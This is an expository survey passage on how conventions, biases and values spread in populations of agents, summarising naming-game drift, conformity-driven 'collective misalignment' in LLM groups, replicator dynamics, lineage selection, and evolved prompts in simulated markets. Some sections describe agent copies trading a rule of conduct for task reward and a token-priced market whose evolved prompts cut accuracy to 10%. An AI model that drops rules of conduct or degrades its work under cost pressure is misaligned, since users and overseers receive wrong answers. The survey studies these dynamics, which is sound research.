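Chance can also push a population in a particular direction. Rice shows that small populations tend to move towards traits whose bearers have steady numbers of offspring. In a population of two foragers, suppose a cautious one always leaves one offspring, while a gambler leaves none or two with equal probability, so both average one. If the gambler leaves none, the next generation has no gamblers, and if it leaves two, two-thirds of the next generation are gamblers. The gamblers' average share is therefore one-third,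 down from a half. In a very large population, the gamblers' wins and losses balance out, and their share stays at a half.

### A model in which agents agree by chance

Luck can also decide what a group of language models agrees on. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, studied this with a naming game, in which agents repeatedly choose a name for the same thing and learn from each other's choices. The underlying model works as follows:

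1. Each of *N* agents has a private belief, which is a set of probabilities for the available labels. At the start, every label is equally likely.
2. Two agents meet at random, one as speaker and the other as listener.
3. The speaker picks a label at random according to its belief and sends it. In some versions it picks and sends several labels.
4. The listener moves part of the way towards the message. Its new belief is (1 − α) × old belief + α × message, where α is the adaptation rate.

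Suppose the labels are Dog and Cat, α is 0.2, and an evenly divided listener hears "Dog". Its belief in Dog rises from 50% to 60%. When it next speaks, it will say "Dog" with 60% probability, so it may pass this random shift on to another agent.

#### Why sampling is enough

A speaker who is evenly split between "Dog" and "Cat" but can send only one word has to pick one, and the listener's belief shifts one way or the other. If the speaker could send its whole belief, a listener who was also at 50–50 would stay there.

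When the labels are evenly matched, these moves are as likely to push the group's average belief up as down, and later moves don't tend to undo earlier ones. Once the average reaches 55% for Dog, about 55% of messages are "Dog", which on average keeps it at 55% rather than pulling it back to 50%. The average therefore wanders until it gets close to 0% or 100%, where nearly every message is the same and little randomness is left to move it.

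Tanaka measures agreement by squaring the average probability of each label and adding the squares. For two labels, this sum is 0.5 when the group is evenly divided and 1 when everyone is certain of the same label. Starting from an even split, each exchange of a single label raises the sum by α²/(2*N*²) on average, whichever label the speaker says. With eight agents and α = 0.2, the first exchange moves the average belief from 50% to 51.25% or 48.75%, and the sum rises from 0.5 to about 0.5003 in either case.

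Tanaka calls this process memetic drift, by analogy with random drift in genetics. When α = 1, the listener adopts the label it hears, and one can prove that the group reaches full agreement and that each label's probability of winning equals its starting share. For smaller α there is no such proof, because beliefs can approach certainty without reaching it, but simulated groups still settle on one label.

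#### Time to consensus

If the agents' beliefs stay fairly similar to one another, the time a neutral group needs to agree grows in proportion to

*mN*²/α² exchanges, or *mN*/α² rounds

where *m* is the number of labels in each message and a round is *N* exchanges. With α = 0.2 and one label per message, this gives 1,600 exchanges for 8 agents and 16 million for 800. In rounds, the figures are 200 and 20,000. Near-complete agreement takes a small multiple of these times. Longer messages slow the process because they represent the speaker's belief more accurately, which leaves less to chance.

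#### When a weak bias takes over

Now suppose that speakers slightly favour Cat. Tanaka represents this by multiplying the odds of saying "Cat" by *e* raised to the power *h*. With *h* = 0.01, an evenly divided agent says "Cat" 50.25% of the time. The probability that the group ends up with Cat is approximately

1 / (1 + exp(−*mNh*/α))

The bias starts to matter more than chance when *mNh*/α is about 1, or when the group size *N* is about α/(*mh*). With *h* = 0.01, α = 0.2 and *m* = 1, that is 20 agents.

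| Agents | *mNh*/α | Runs won by the favoured label |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 20 | 1 | 73% |
| 100 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 800 | 40 | Almost all |

The formula compares a steady push with random jolts. In each round, the push is proportional to α*h* regardless of group size, while the variance of the jolts is proportional to α²/(*mN*). Adding agents therefore weakens the jolts without changing the push. Raising the adaptation rate α strengthens both, but the variance of the jolts grows faster than the push. Doubling α to 0.4 would move the crossover to 40 agents, and sending four labels at a time would move it to 5.

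A bias this small would be almost impossible to find by testing single agents, because distinguishing 50.25% from 50% by two standard errors takes about 160,000 answers. Yet the same bias would determine the outcome of nearly every run with 800 agents.

### Tests on language models

Tanaka tested the model on groups of GPT-4o and groups of Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents had to name an object using one of three made-up five-letter labels. They received no reward, and there was no right answer. Each prompt showed the agent the last ten labels it had received from others and listed the options in a newly shuffled order. Groups ranged from 2 to 32 agents, with five runs for each size.

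The groups behaved much as the model predicts. At first, agreement rose at a rate close to 1/*N*² per exchange, and the number of exchanges needed to reach consensus grew roughly in proportion to *N*². For each language model, a single value of α fitted groups of all sizes fairly well. In a further test with four GPT-4o agents and ten labels, agents sent up to four labels per message, and the early rate of agreement was proportional to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of labels per message.

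Another set of runs used GPT-4o agents and the labels Dog and Cat. With 8 agents, the winning label varied from run to run, while with 800 it was consistently Cat. This matches the predicted shift from luck to bias as the population grows, though the figures in the table are based on an invented bias, not these agents.

Five runs per group size is too few for a process that depends so much on chance. Runs also stopped after 30 rounds, and Tanaka calculated the time to consensus only from runs that reached it. Since large groups are slower, this probably makes their times look shorter than they are. The value of α was fitted to the results, so the tests are better evidence for how agreement changes with group size than for the claim that each agent updates its belief by a fixed fraction.

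### Groups that earn points for agreeing

Earlier experiments gave agents a reason to agree. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) randomly paired agents from a group of 24. Each agent chose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, and its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a group.

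All four models tested reached a shared letter, and all but the oldest, Llama 2, did so by about round 15. Groups of up to 200 agents agreed in a similar number of rounds, but in Tanaka's neutral model the number of rounds grows in proportion to group size. The reward probably explains the difference, since agents that learn from success do more than absorb random messages. With two letters to choose from, an agent that had matched its first partner repeated its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that had failed switched 97.3% of the time.

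Agents choosing between the letters Q and M also showed a bias that did not appear in their first move. Agents running on Llama 3.1 began with M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. By their third encounter they chose M 56.3% of the time, and groups went on to settle on M more often than Q. The bias came from how agents responded to particular histories. After failing with M and then with Q, an agent chose M 84.8% of the time, but after failing with Q and then with M, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. These two percentages would have been equal if the model had treated the letters as interchangeable.

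Agents who always used the other letter could also overturn an established convention. The share of the group needed ranged from about 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was in use. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started out agreeing on the weaker letter abandoned it even without such agents.

#### The effect of group size

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extended the game to much larger groups. They recorded how likely a language model was to choose each of two words after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five encounters. Simulated agents then drew their choices from these records, which avoided running the model at every turn. The study used four models and eleven pairs of words, many of them social categories such as "man" and "woman".

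In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened the preference single agents began with, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes produced one where they had none. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" started out neutral. Across four increasing group sizes, the share of runs that settled on "African" was 62.6%, 72.0%, 98.1% and 100%. In most cases, a large enough group always chose the same word. The size required ranged from 2 agents for one combination of model and words to about 10,000 for another.

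This is the same general pattern as in Tanaka's model, where luck matters less as groups grow. But in Tanaka's model the label that speakers favour has the better chance at every group size, whereas groups playing the game with points can reverse a single agent's preference. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". This can happen because agents respond differently to a history of matches and failures than to an empty memory. Testing a fresh agent would therefore give the wrong answer about such a group, even with unlimited data.

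### From labels to values

All these experiments concern labels. An agent that calls an object "Cat" has not come to pursue anything, and even a word such as "African" was only a token for agents to match. Flint Ashery and colleagues list more sensitive human norms as a subject for later work, and Tanaka leaves open whether a society of well-aligned agents would stay well aligned. The laws of memetic drift would apply to values only if values shared several properties that labels have almost by definition.

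The agents would have to be nearly indifferent between the values at the start, and they would have to adopt a value in proportion to how often they encountered it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested something closer to values, with nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions on topics such as social justice and the environment. An agent saw what everyone else in its group currently supported and then stated its own position. Its answers fitted the formula

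probability of choosing A = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(*m* + *b*))]

Here *m* is the share of the group supporting A minus the share supporting B, β is the strength of conformity, and *b* is the model's own leaning towards A. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Under neutral copying, an agent facing an 80% majority would join it 80% of the time. With β = 2 and no leaning, the formula gives 92%.

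Conformity of this kind can trap a group. With β = 2 and *b* = 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A 69% of the time, so the group will almost certainly end up with A. But a group that starts out nearly unanimous for B settles at about 94% for B and tends to stay there. In Tanaka's model, a weak bias is more decisive when there are more agents. Here, a larger group should be less likely to leave B, because more agents would have to choose A by chance to break the majority.

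De Marzo and colleagues found such traps for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Google's Gemma 3 27B, and for about 30% with ChatGPT. Groups of 50 Gemma agents that started evenly divided between gender self-identification and classification by biological sex moved to the former. When 90% of the agents started with the latter, virtually every group stayed with it. Given renewable energy and fossil fuels, the same model always ended up with renewable energy. (The "misalignment" in the paper's title means a departure from the position a group reaches from an even start, and implies nothing about which position is right.)

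A group could also keep a position after the agents who caused it were gone. The researchers added 35 agents who always supported biological classification to a group of 50 that favoured self-identification, and later removed the 35. The remaining agents continued to support biological classification, although they remembered nothing from earlier turns and saw only what the others currently supported.

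Unlike made-up labels, values also affect an agent's success. A forager that comes to love coins eats less, and its neighbours may stop copying it or outbreed it. In Tanaka's terms, any such advantage or disadvantage acts as a bias, and in a large group even a small bias would outweigh luck. Drift would matter mainly in small groups or for values that make little difference to success.

Learners would also have to see the value. Unlike a label, a value is not fully visible in a message, as with the foragers in the coinless valley. A group could therefore agree on what to do while its members' values remained as varied as before.

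Finally, the change would have to last. Tanaka's agents stored the group's convention in a list of ten recent labels, and the underlying language model never changed. If that list had been deleted, an agent would have gone back to choosing almost at random. A value acquired by drift would have to survive such a deletion, for instance because developers had used the group's conversations to train the next model.

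## What it means for a population to have an objective

Tanaka's agents agreed on a label without pursuing anything. When a population does seem to pursue something, such as coins, the claim that coins are its objective can mean three things:

- The *average value* is the mean of the members' own values, such as the mean coin coefficient of all living foragers.
- The *apparent goal* is the goal that would best explain what the population does, if an observer treated the whole population as one agent.
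- The *favoured quantity* is whatever the copying process tends to raise over time, such as the number of offspring an agent leaves.

### Three answers for the coin collectors

The Ents in Bailey's simulation show how far these can differ. Under the slow rise in coins, the average value that surviving populations placed on coins fell almost to zero, whether or not the Ents' bodies could evolve.

The populations appeared to have different goals. Those with fixed bodies left many coins on the ground, while the population Bailey describes, whose bodies evolved, eventually cleared nearly all of them.

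In both, the process favoured whatever led an Ent to leave more young than its neighbours. This differs from favouring the survival of the population. Under the fast rise, every population with evolving bodies died out even though the rules of inheritance were the same.

A population's average values can also differ from the quantity that selection favours. The Ents that came to live on weak vitamins ended with an eating coefficient close to zero, although they still needed energy to breed.

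An average can hide differences between members of a population. A mean coin coefficient of 0.5 could describe a valley of moderate foragers, or one where half the foragers love coins and half ignore them. The coefficients also need a common scale. A forager with coefficients of 10 for food and 2 for coins makes the same best choices as one with 1 and 0.2, yet the mean coin coefficient of the two is 1.1. Bailey's Ents avoid this scale problem because every Ent has a pain coefficient of −1, which gives their other coefficients a common scale.

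### Learning and selection by the same equation

In some populations, copying follows the same equation as learning by a single agent, which makes the favoured quantity much easier to identify. *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) proved such a link for Cross learning, a very simple form of reinforcement learning named after the economist John G. Cross. The learner keeps a probability for each action. When an action brings a reward *r* between 0 and 1, the learner raises that action's probability from *p* to *p* + *r*(1 − *p*) and shrinks every other probability by the fraction *r*.

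Take the forager who scores the bushes at 3 and the coin road at 1, and divide both scores by 5 to get rewards of 0.6 and 0.2. If the forager starts out undecided, a trip to the bushes raises its probability of going there from 50% to 80%, and a trip to the road lowers it to 40%. Each trip is equally likely, so the probability rises to 60% on average. In general,

expected change in *p* = *p* × (reward of the action − average reward)

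which here gives 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1. This is the replicator equation, with the probabilities of one learner in place of the shares of a population.

A real learner jumps around this average, so Börgers and Sarin's theorem describes the limit as the steps become tiny, over a fixed stretch of time. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, multiplied each step by 0.001 and found that simulated Cross learners followed the replicator equation closely. Over longer periods, chance can still decide the outcome. If the bushes and the road score the same, the equation predicts no change, but a Cross learner with a fixed step size wanders until it almost always goes to one of them, much as Tanaka's groups settled on a label.

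The link does not hold unchanged for every learning rule. In the abstract of a working-paper version, Börgers and Sarin report that when their conditions fail, a second effect called "probability matching" operates alongside the replicator process. Bloembergen and colleagues describe a version of Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, in which exploration adds a mutation-like term.

#### A swarm that learns by imitation

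Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues (2024), in *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent*, started with the population. Suppose half of a very large population goes to the bushes and half to the road. Each forager meets another at random and switches to the other's choice with a probability equal to the other's reward. Road-goers who meet bush-goers make up a quarter of the population, and 60% of them switch, so 15% of the population moves to the bushes. Meanwhile, 5% moves to the road. The share at the bushes rises from 50% to 60%, which is exactly the Cross learner's expected step. Soma and colleagues define a population's "hive mind" as the shares of the population making each choice, treated as one agent's policy, together with the way those shares change.

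Soma and colleagues' main result concerns honeybees choosing a nest site. In a simplified model, each scout visits a site and then dances for a time proportional to its quality. Other scouts adopt the site of the first dance they come across. If half of the scouts are at a site of quality 0.6 and half at one of quality 0.2, three-quarters of the dancing is for the better site, so 75% of the scouts go there next. This 25-point increase is the replicator equation's 10 points divided by the average quality of 0.4. They proved that this update is also the expected step of a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which they named Maynard-Cross Learning.

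No bee in the model compares two sites or tries to find the best one. The swarm still has a favoured quantity, which is whatever determines how long the bees dance. If they danced longer for sites containing coins, the swarm would learn to choose those sites.

These equivalences are exact only for an infinite population whose members mix freely and all follow the same rule. In simulations with ten sites, a swarm of 500 scouts followed the theory closely and settled on the best site, while much smaller swarms often settled on a worse one. The theory also worked well when each scout had only five neighbours, but with one neighbour, copying did not favour any site. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* reports that even a tiny chance of using a different learning rule can shift a population to a different equilibrium.

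Step size also matters, because a population and a learner that follow the same equation when steps are tiny can behave quite differently when steps are large. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compared reproduction, imitation and a learning rule called exponential weights, all of which turn into the replicator equation when steps are tiny. They used a game with two options, each of which becomes less attractive as more agents choose it. Reproduction settled down whatever the step size. With large steps, imitation settled in some versions of the game and became chaotic in others, and exponential weights almost always became chaotic.

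#### When following rewards lowers them

If each option's reward stays fixed, the replicator equation raises the average reward at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards. In the example, the variance is 0.04, and moving from 50% to 60% at the bushes raises the average from 0.40 to 0.44. The average can't fall, so it is the favoured quantity.

That guarantee no longer holds when rewards depend on what others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so Cross learners shift towards defection. If two learners start out mostly cooperating, their rewards fall from about 3 points each to 1, even though each has followed its own rewards throughout. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning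 Agents in Population Games* (2020) reports the same shift to defection in a very large population of Cross learners.

### When all copies share the same luck

The bees in Soma and colleagues' basic model sample sites separately, so one bee's bad luck does not affect the rest. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which chance affects every agent at once. Its model follows a lineage of copies of an AI agent. In each generation, each copy either completes an assigned task or follows a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. The environment rewards every copy that completes the task in 80% of generations, and every copy that follows the rule in the other 20%. A rewarded copy leaves *m* copies, and the others leave none.

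An individual copy does best by always choosing the task, which is rewarded 80% of the time. A copy that chooses the task with probability 0.8 and conduct with probability 0.2 is rewarded only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.

For the lineage, let *f* be the share of copies that choose the task. The lineage's size changes by a factor of *mf* when the environment rewards the task and *m*(1 − *f*) when it rewards conduct. These factors multiply from one generation to the next, so their logarithms add, and the long-run growth rate is

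log *m* + 0.8 log *f* + 0.2 log(1 − *f*)

At the maximum, a small change in *f* makes no difference, so 0.8/*f* = 0.2/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.8. The table converts growth rates into growth factors for *m* = 2.

| Share choosing the task | One copy's chance of a reward | Lineage's long-run growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.21 |
| 90% | 74% | 1.16 |
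| 99% | 79.4% | 0.79 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 (dies out) |

Over ten generations, eight of which reward the task, the 80/20 lineage grows by a factor of 1.6⁸ × 0.4², or about 6.9. A lineage that always chooses the task disappears in the first generation that rewards conduct, which arrives after five generations on average.

Averages across many lineages hide this. Lineages that always choose the task grow by a factor of 1.6 per generation on average, so after ten generations their mean size is 110 times its starting value. But 89% of them have died out by then, and the few survivors, each 1,024 times its original size, account for the whole mean. Brennan and colleagues compare the 80/20 mixture to a gambler who maximises long-run wealth by dividing it among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities.

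#### Where the result fails

If each copy's luck were independent, good and bad luck would average out within a large lineage. Its growth factor would then be *m*[0.8*f* + 0.2(1 − *f*)] in every generation, which is highest at *f* = 1, so always choosing the task would be best for the lineage as well. Brennan and colleagues also worked out cases in between, finding that the best share for the task is 88% if all copies have the same luck in half of the generations, and 97% if they do in a tenth of them.

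The result also requires the wrong choice to be fatal. If a copy that chooses the task in a conduct generation still leaves a tenth of the usual number of copies, the best share of copies choosing the task rises to 89%. If it leaves a fifth or more, every copy should choose the task.

The derivation also assumes that the reward frequencies stay constant and do not depend on what the copies do, and that the lineage is large enough for exactly 80% of copies to choose the task. In a lineage of five copies that choose independently, all five would choose the task about a third of the time, and the lineage would end if this happened in a conduct generation.

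#### Selection that works like Bayesian learning

Brennan and colleagues found another equivalence, between selection among lineages and Bayesian learning. Suppose a population begins with many lineages, each with a fixed *f*, spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the task is rewarded in eight of the first ten generations, each lineage grows in proportion to *f*⁸(1 − *f*)². Weighted by lineage size, the average share choosing the task is then (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75%. A single agent that began with no opinion and updated its estimate by Bayes' rule would also arrive at 75%. The population has learned, although no lineage has changed its behaviour. The equivalence requires copies to inherit *f* unchanged, and selection cannot reach the best mixture if no lineage starts with it.

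Selection in this model favours a higher long-run growth rate for the lineage, even though a copy's own chance of a reward can fall as the lineage adapts. Selection acts only on what the copies do, so the model doesn't determine what they value. The same conduct could come from a copy that respects the rule or from one that picks at random.

### Populations with built-in morals

Even complete knowledge of every member's values may not reveal what a population will do. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, built nine populations of 16 reinforcement learners, each with a fixed reward function. Selfish agents wanted only their own points. Four other types got their reward from one of the following:

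- the two players' combined points;
- equality between the two players' points;
- cooperating with anyone;
- obeying a rule against defecting on a partner who had cooperated last time, with a 5-point penalty for breaking it.

Four more types had the opposite aims. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each of the others. The agents could see everyone's last move. They chose partners and played a version of the prisoner's dilemma for 30,000 episodes.

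Some outcomes matched the majority's values. When most agents valued combined points or kindness, cooperation reached about 70%. But cooperation levels were similar whether the majority valued equality or inequality. Majorities that valued equality did produce the most equal scores, largely because both partners defected.

More strangely, the rule-followers preferred partners who defected, because an agent can't break a rule against betraying cooperators while playing with a defector. The simulation's random moves probably strengthened this preference. Agents acted at random 5% of the time, so even a rule-follower that meant to cooperate would defect in 2.5% of games. These accidental defections brought an average penalty of about an eighth of a point per game with a partner who had just cooperated, and none with a defector. The rule-followers earned the fewest game points of any type, while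 the hostile agents they chose did especially well.

One type's values also changed how another type behaved. In most populations, selfish agents learned to defect most of the time. But where equality-lovers were the majority, selfish agents learned to cooperate about half the time, as the equality-lovers did.

The rule-followers' choice of partners makes sense in hindsight, so these outcomes are predictable, but only by someone who knows how agents find partners as well as what they value. The study covers only one game and one size of majority. It also involves no copying, so these populations have average values and apparent goals but no favoured quantity.

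### Bailey's hidden goals

Bailey argues that one can't work backwards from an evolved reward function to the goal it serves. In his thought experiment, the eating coefficient rises under RULE to its maximum of 1 while the others fall to low levels. Two explanations fit this result equally well. Survival may depend above all on getting as much food as possible. Or the Ents, by all concentrating on eating, may crowd out a second species that would otherwise have competed with them for space, in which case some other habit might have freed up the space just as well.

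The foragers in the coinless valley posed a similar problem, because their reward functions could not be inferred from their behaviour. In Bailey's example, even knowing a reward function is not enough to tell why it spread. Bailey expects the difficulty to grow as reward components multiply and behaviour becomes more complex, and concludes that hidden goals will probably remain undiscovered.

The thought experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the coefficients alone are not enough. An experimenter could remove the second species and see whether the eating coefficient still rises. Bailey also doubts that an open-ended world has any single measure of success. If Bailey is right, there may be no one hidden goal to recover, only several descriptions that fit equally well.

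### Is a collective objective only a manner of speaking?

A sceptic could say that once someone has described how bees dance, Ents breed and foragers copy one another, talk of a "collective objective" adds nothing. This is largely right for average values. A mean coin coefficient is a statistic, like mean height, which no one takes to be a population's goal. An apparent goal is an interpretation, and different interpretations can fit the same behaviour.

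A favoured quantity is harder to dismiss because we can use it to make predictions that an experiment can test. Someone who knew that RULE favours births could have predicted that the coefficient would fall for Bailey's coins and rise for the vitamins. The founders' average values were identical, so nobody could have predicted the difference from them.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, sets a strict standard for treating one model as another. A mapping between them must preserve how well each strategy does, and therefore which strategies are solutions. For example, researchers often treat the other agents in a game as part of one learner's environment, which is correct while those agents keep their policies fixed and fails once they learn too. The hive mind fares well by this standard under its own assumptions, because an infinite swarm and its matching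 learner have the same average reward and change by the same equation, so a proof about where one ends up also applies to the other. For a swarm of 500, the equivalence is an approximation that has to be checked in simulation.

Some populations have no favoured quantity. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Bloembergen and colleagues show that under the replicator equation the players' probabilities of showing heads circle around 50–50 and keep returning to where they started. No function of those probabilities can rise all the way around a loop, so the process favours none of them, even though each player has a clear aim. Claims about a collective objective can therefore be false, which suggests they are more than a way of talking.

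The sceptic is right to object to words such as "wants" and "plans", because the hive mind chooses among a fixed set of options and does so in the same way whatever the circumstances. It also has no memory of abandoned sites, so once the last scout has left one, imitation alone can never bring the swarm back, even if the chosen site deteriorates and the abandoned one would now be better. Real bees avoid this because a few scouts commit to sites that no other bee has advertised to them.

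## Language-model agents copied and selected over generations

A language-model agent's behavior can change without retraining. An experimenter can run twenty agents on the same model, give each a different text to read before it acts, and copy the texts of the agents that do best to new agents. Because the texts vary, get passed on and affect success, they can evolve while the model stays the same.

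Some texts are closer to values than others. "Treat the group's total as what matters" would express a value, because an agent could pursue it in any game. "Give half, then match what others give" is a strategy, which could serve several goals. "Answer without showing your working" is a habit, a way of acting without a stated goal.

An agent can also inherit a memory. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports that all six models lost knowledge when one agent left a note for its successor. A chain of eight agents got about as far as a single agent had after four lives. Most of the loss disappeared when an agent that could read the full record wrote the note. When agents share one memory, someone or something has to decide which entries to keep. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that designers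 should make the rules for this explicit.

*An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* (2023) describes an early experiment that came fairly close to copying a value. Each agent inherited a description of its personality, about a dozen words long. A language model turned the description into a fixed rule for playing a game, and agents with higher payoffs left more offspring. Occasionally the model reworded a description to make it slightly more cooperative or more selfish, so the experimenters had decided in advance which kind of value could change.

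### Advice in the donor game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had agents pass on strategies for sharing. Twelve agents began with 10 units each and played 12 rounds in pairs. The donor in each pair could give away units, and the recipient received twice as many. Agents swapped roles each round and never met the same partner twice, so an agent could benefit from giving only through its reputation. A donor saw what its partner had given in the previous round, what that partner's own partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. The agents would finish with an average of 30,720 units if everyone always gave everything, and with 10 if nobody gave anything.

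The six richest agents survived to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores as advice, and each wrote a one-sentence strategy. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs per model.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations grew richer on average over the generations, while GPT-4o populations grew slightly poorer in all five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash populations showed little lasting improvement. One first-generation Claude strategy opened by donating 40%, while a tenth-generation one opened with 62% and included a long formula for giving less to stingy partners. In the GPT-4o examples, the opening donation fell from 20% to 6%.

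Cooperation failed to develop in two of Claude's five runs. Average donations in those two started at 44% and 47%, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the others. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation needs a minimum level of generosity at the start. Five runs are weak evidence for this, because even if initial generosity had no effect, the two failures would be the two runs with the least generous starts one time in ten.

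The agents inherited a strategy. The instructions told every agent in every generation to finish with as many units as possible, so a generous agent in the tenth generation had the same stated goal as the least generous agent in the first. The two kinds of population had settled on different ways of pursuing that goal, and GPT-4o's way left all of its agents with fewer units.

The cause of the trends is less clear. Selection kept the richest agents, but newcomers could also improve the advice by thinking about the game. The model might also have made any advice more generous, or more cautious, regardless of its merits. In the best Claude run, newcomers often gave more than the survivors they had learned from, and in the best GPT-4o run they often gave less. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they could not rule out such a bias, and wrote that testing for it would require comparing newcomers'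 strategies against a fixed background population.

### Attitudes copied exactly

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, used a design with no rewriting. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, 25 for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral), and had the strategies turned into computer programs. An agent inherited only an attitude, and for each match it drew one of that attitude's 25 programs at random.

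The population changed by a Moran process, a standard model of selection in small populations:

1. Every agent plays every other agent for 1,000 rounds.
2. One agent leaves a copy, with a probability proportional to its total payoff.
3. The copy replaces an agent chosen at random.
4. The process repeats until only one attitude remains.

Copying was exact, so the effect of luck alone is known without a separate experiment. If attitudes made no difference to payoffs, each attitude's chance of winning would equal its starting share.

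Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated this with four newer models and three ways of asking for strategies, running the process 500 times for each combination of model, request and starting mix. The table gives the percentage of runs with the plainest request that ended with only aggressive agents. "Errors" means each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

| Model | Equal start | Equal start, errors | 8 of 12 aggressive | 8 of 12 aggressive, errors |
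|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Luck alone | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

From an equal start without errors, the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and request, and the neutral attitude narrowly led in the other two. This count overstates the difference between the two attitudes, because their programs often behaved almost identically. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the plain request, each won 49% of runs, as expected if chance decided between them. The low share of aggressive wins is a more reliable result. With GPT-5.4 Mini, aggressive programs won few runs because they earned about 1 point a round against any opponent, while cooperative programs earned 3 with one another.

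Errors helped the aggressive attitude in every combination. Many cooperative programs copy their partner's last move, so a single accidental defection can start a series of retaliations.

The wording of the request also mattered. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked to criticise and rewrite its own strategies, its aggressive programs earned nearly as much as its cooperative ones. In runs that started with eight aggressive agents and had no errors, the aggressive attitude won 59% of the time with this request, compared with 12% without it.

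Zúñiga Bolívar notes that OpenAI's model was the least cooperative in the donor game, whereas GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative here, and suggests that a model's generation matters as well as its maker. But results for the older GPT-4o also differed between the two games. It grew less generous in the donor game, yet in the 2025 prisoner's dilemma its cooperative attitude won most often under two of the three requests. The choice of game or what agents inherit may therefore explain much of the reversal.

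An attitude is closer to a value than a donation formula is, because an agent can be cooperative in many situations, but this design only tests which of three supplied attitudes does best.

### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, let the inherited text change and measured the effect of rewriting alone. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), with new numbers each round. The agents differed only in their system prompts, which a model had produced by rewriting one plain instruction to answer arithmetic questions.

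Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, it paid no fines but was charged 1 unit for each token, or fragment of a word, it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace it, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

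At the start, agents in both markets faced heavy losses. An agent that is right 37% of the time loses 215 units a round on average under the fines, and one that writes 309 tokens loses 209 a round under the token charge. Either would typically last about five rounds. To break even, an agent has to be right 80% of the time under the fines or write no more than 100 tokens under the token charge.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition, with no payments. The program removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts. Each condition had ten runs.

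| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer | Founding prompts with living descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

Late prompts in the first market told agents to work step by step and double-check their calculations. Those in the second included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

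The agents had no information about how the market paid, no feedback and no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the rules either, so the agents could not have planned to cut costs. The market's rules favoured short answers, and the population came to give them.

At 160 tokens, the average agent under the token charge was still losing 60 units a round, so selection for brevity was probably not complete.

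#### Correlated traits

The token market neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy, yet accuracy fell to 10%. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute this to correlated traits, a biological term for characteristics that change together because they have a common basis. Here the common basis is the working that an agent writes out. The experimenters had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so an agent could work through a long multiplication only in the text of its answer, and an agent that wrote less usually did less of the calculation.

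Suppose one agent writes 400 tokens and is right 80% of the time, another writes 100 tokens and is right 10% of the time, and no one checks their answers. Under the token charge, the first loses 300 units a round and goes bankrupt in the fourth round, while the second breaks even. If a copy of the second replaces the first, average length falls from 250 tokens to 100, and average accuracy falls from 45% to 10%.

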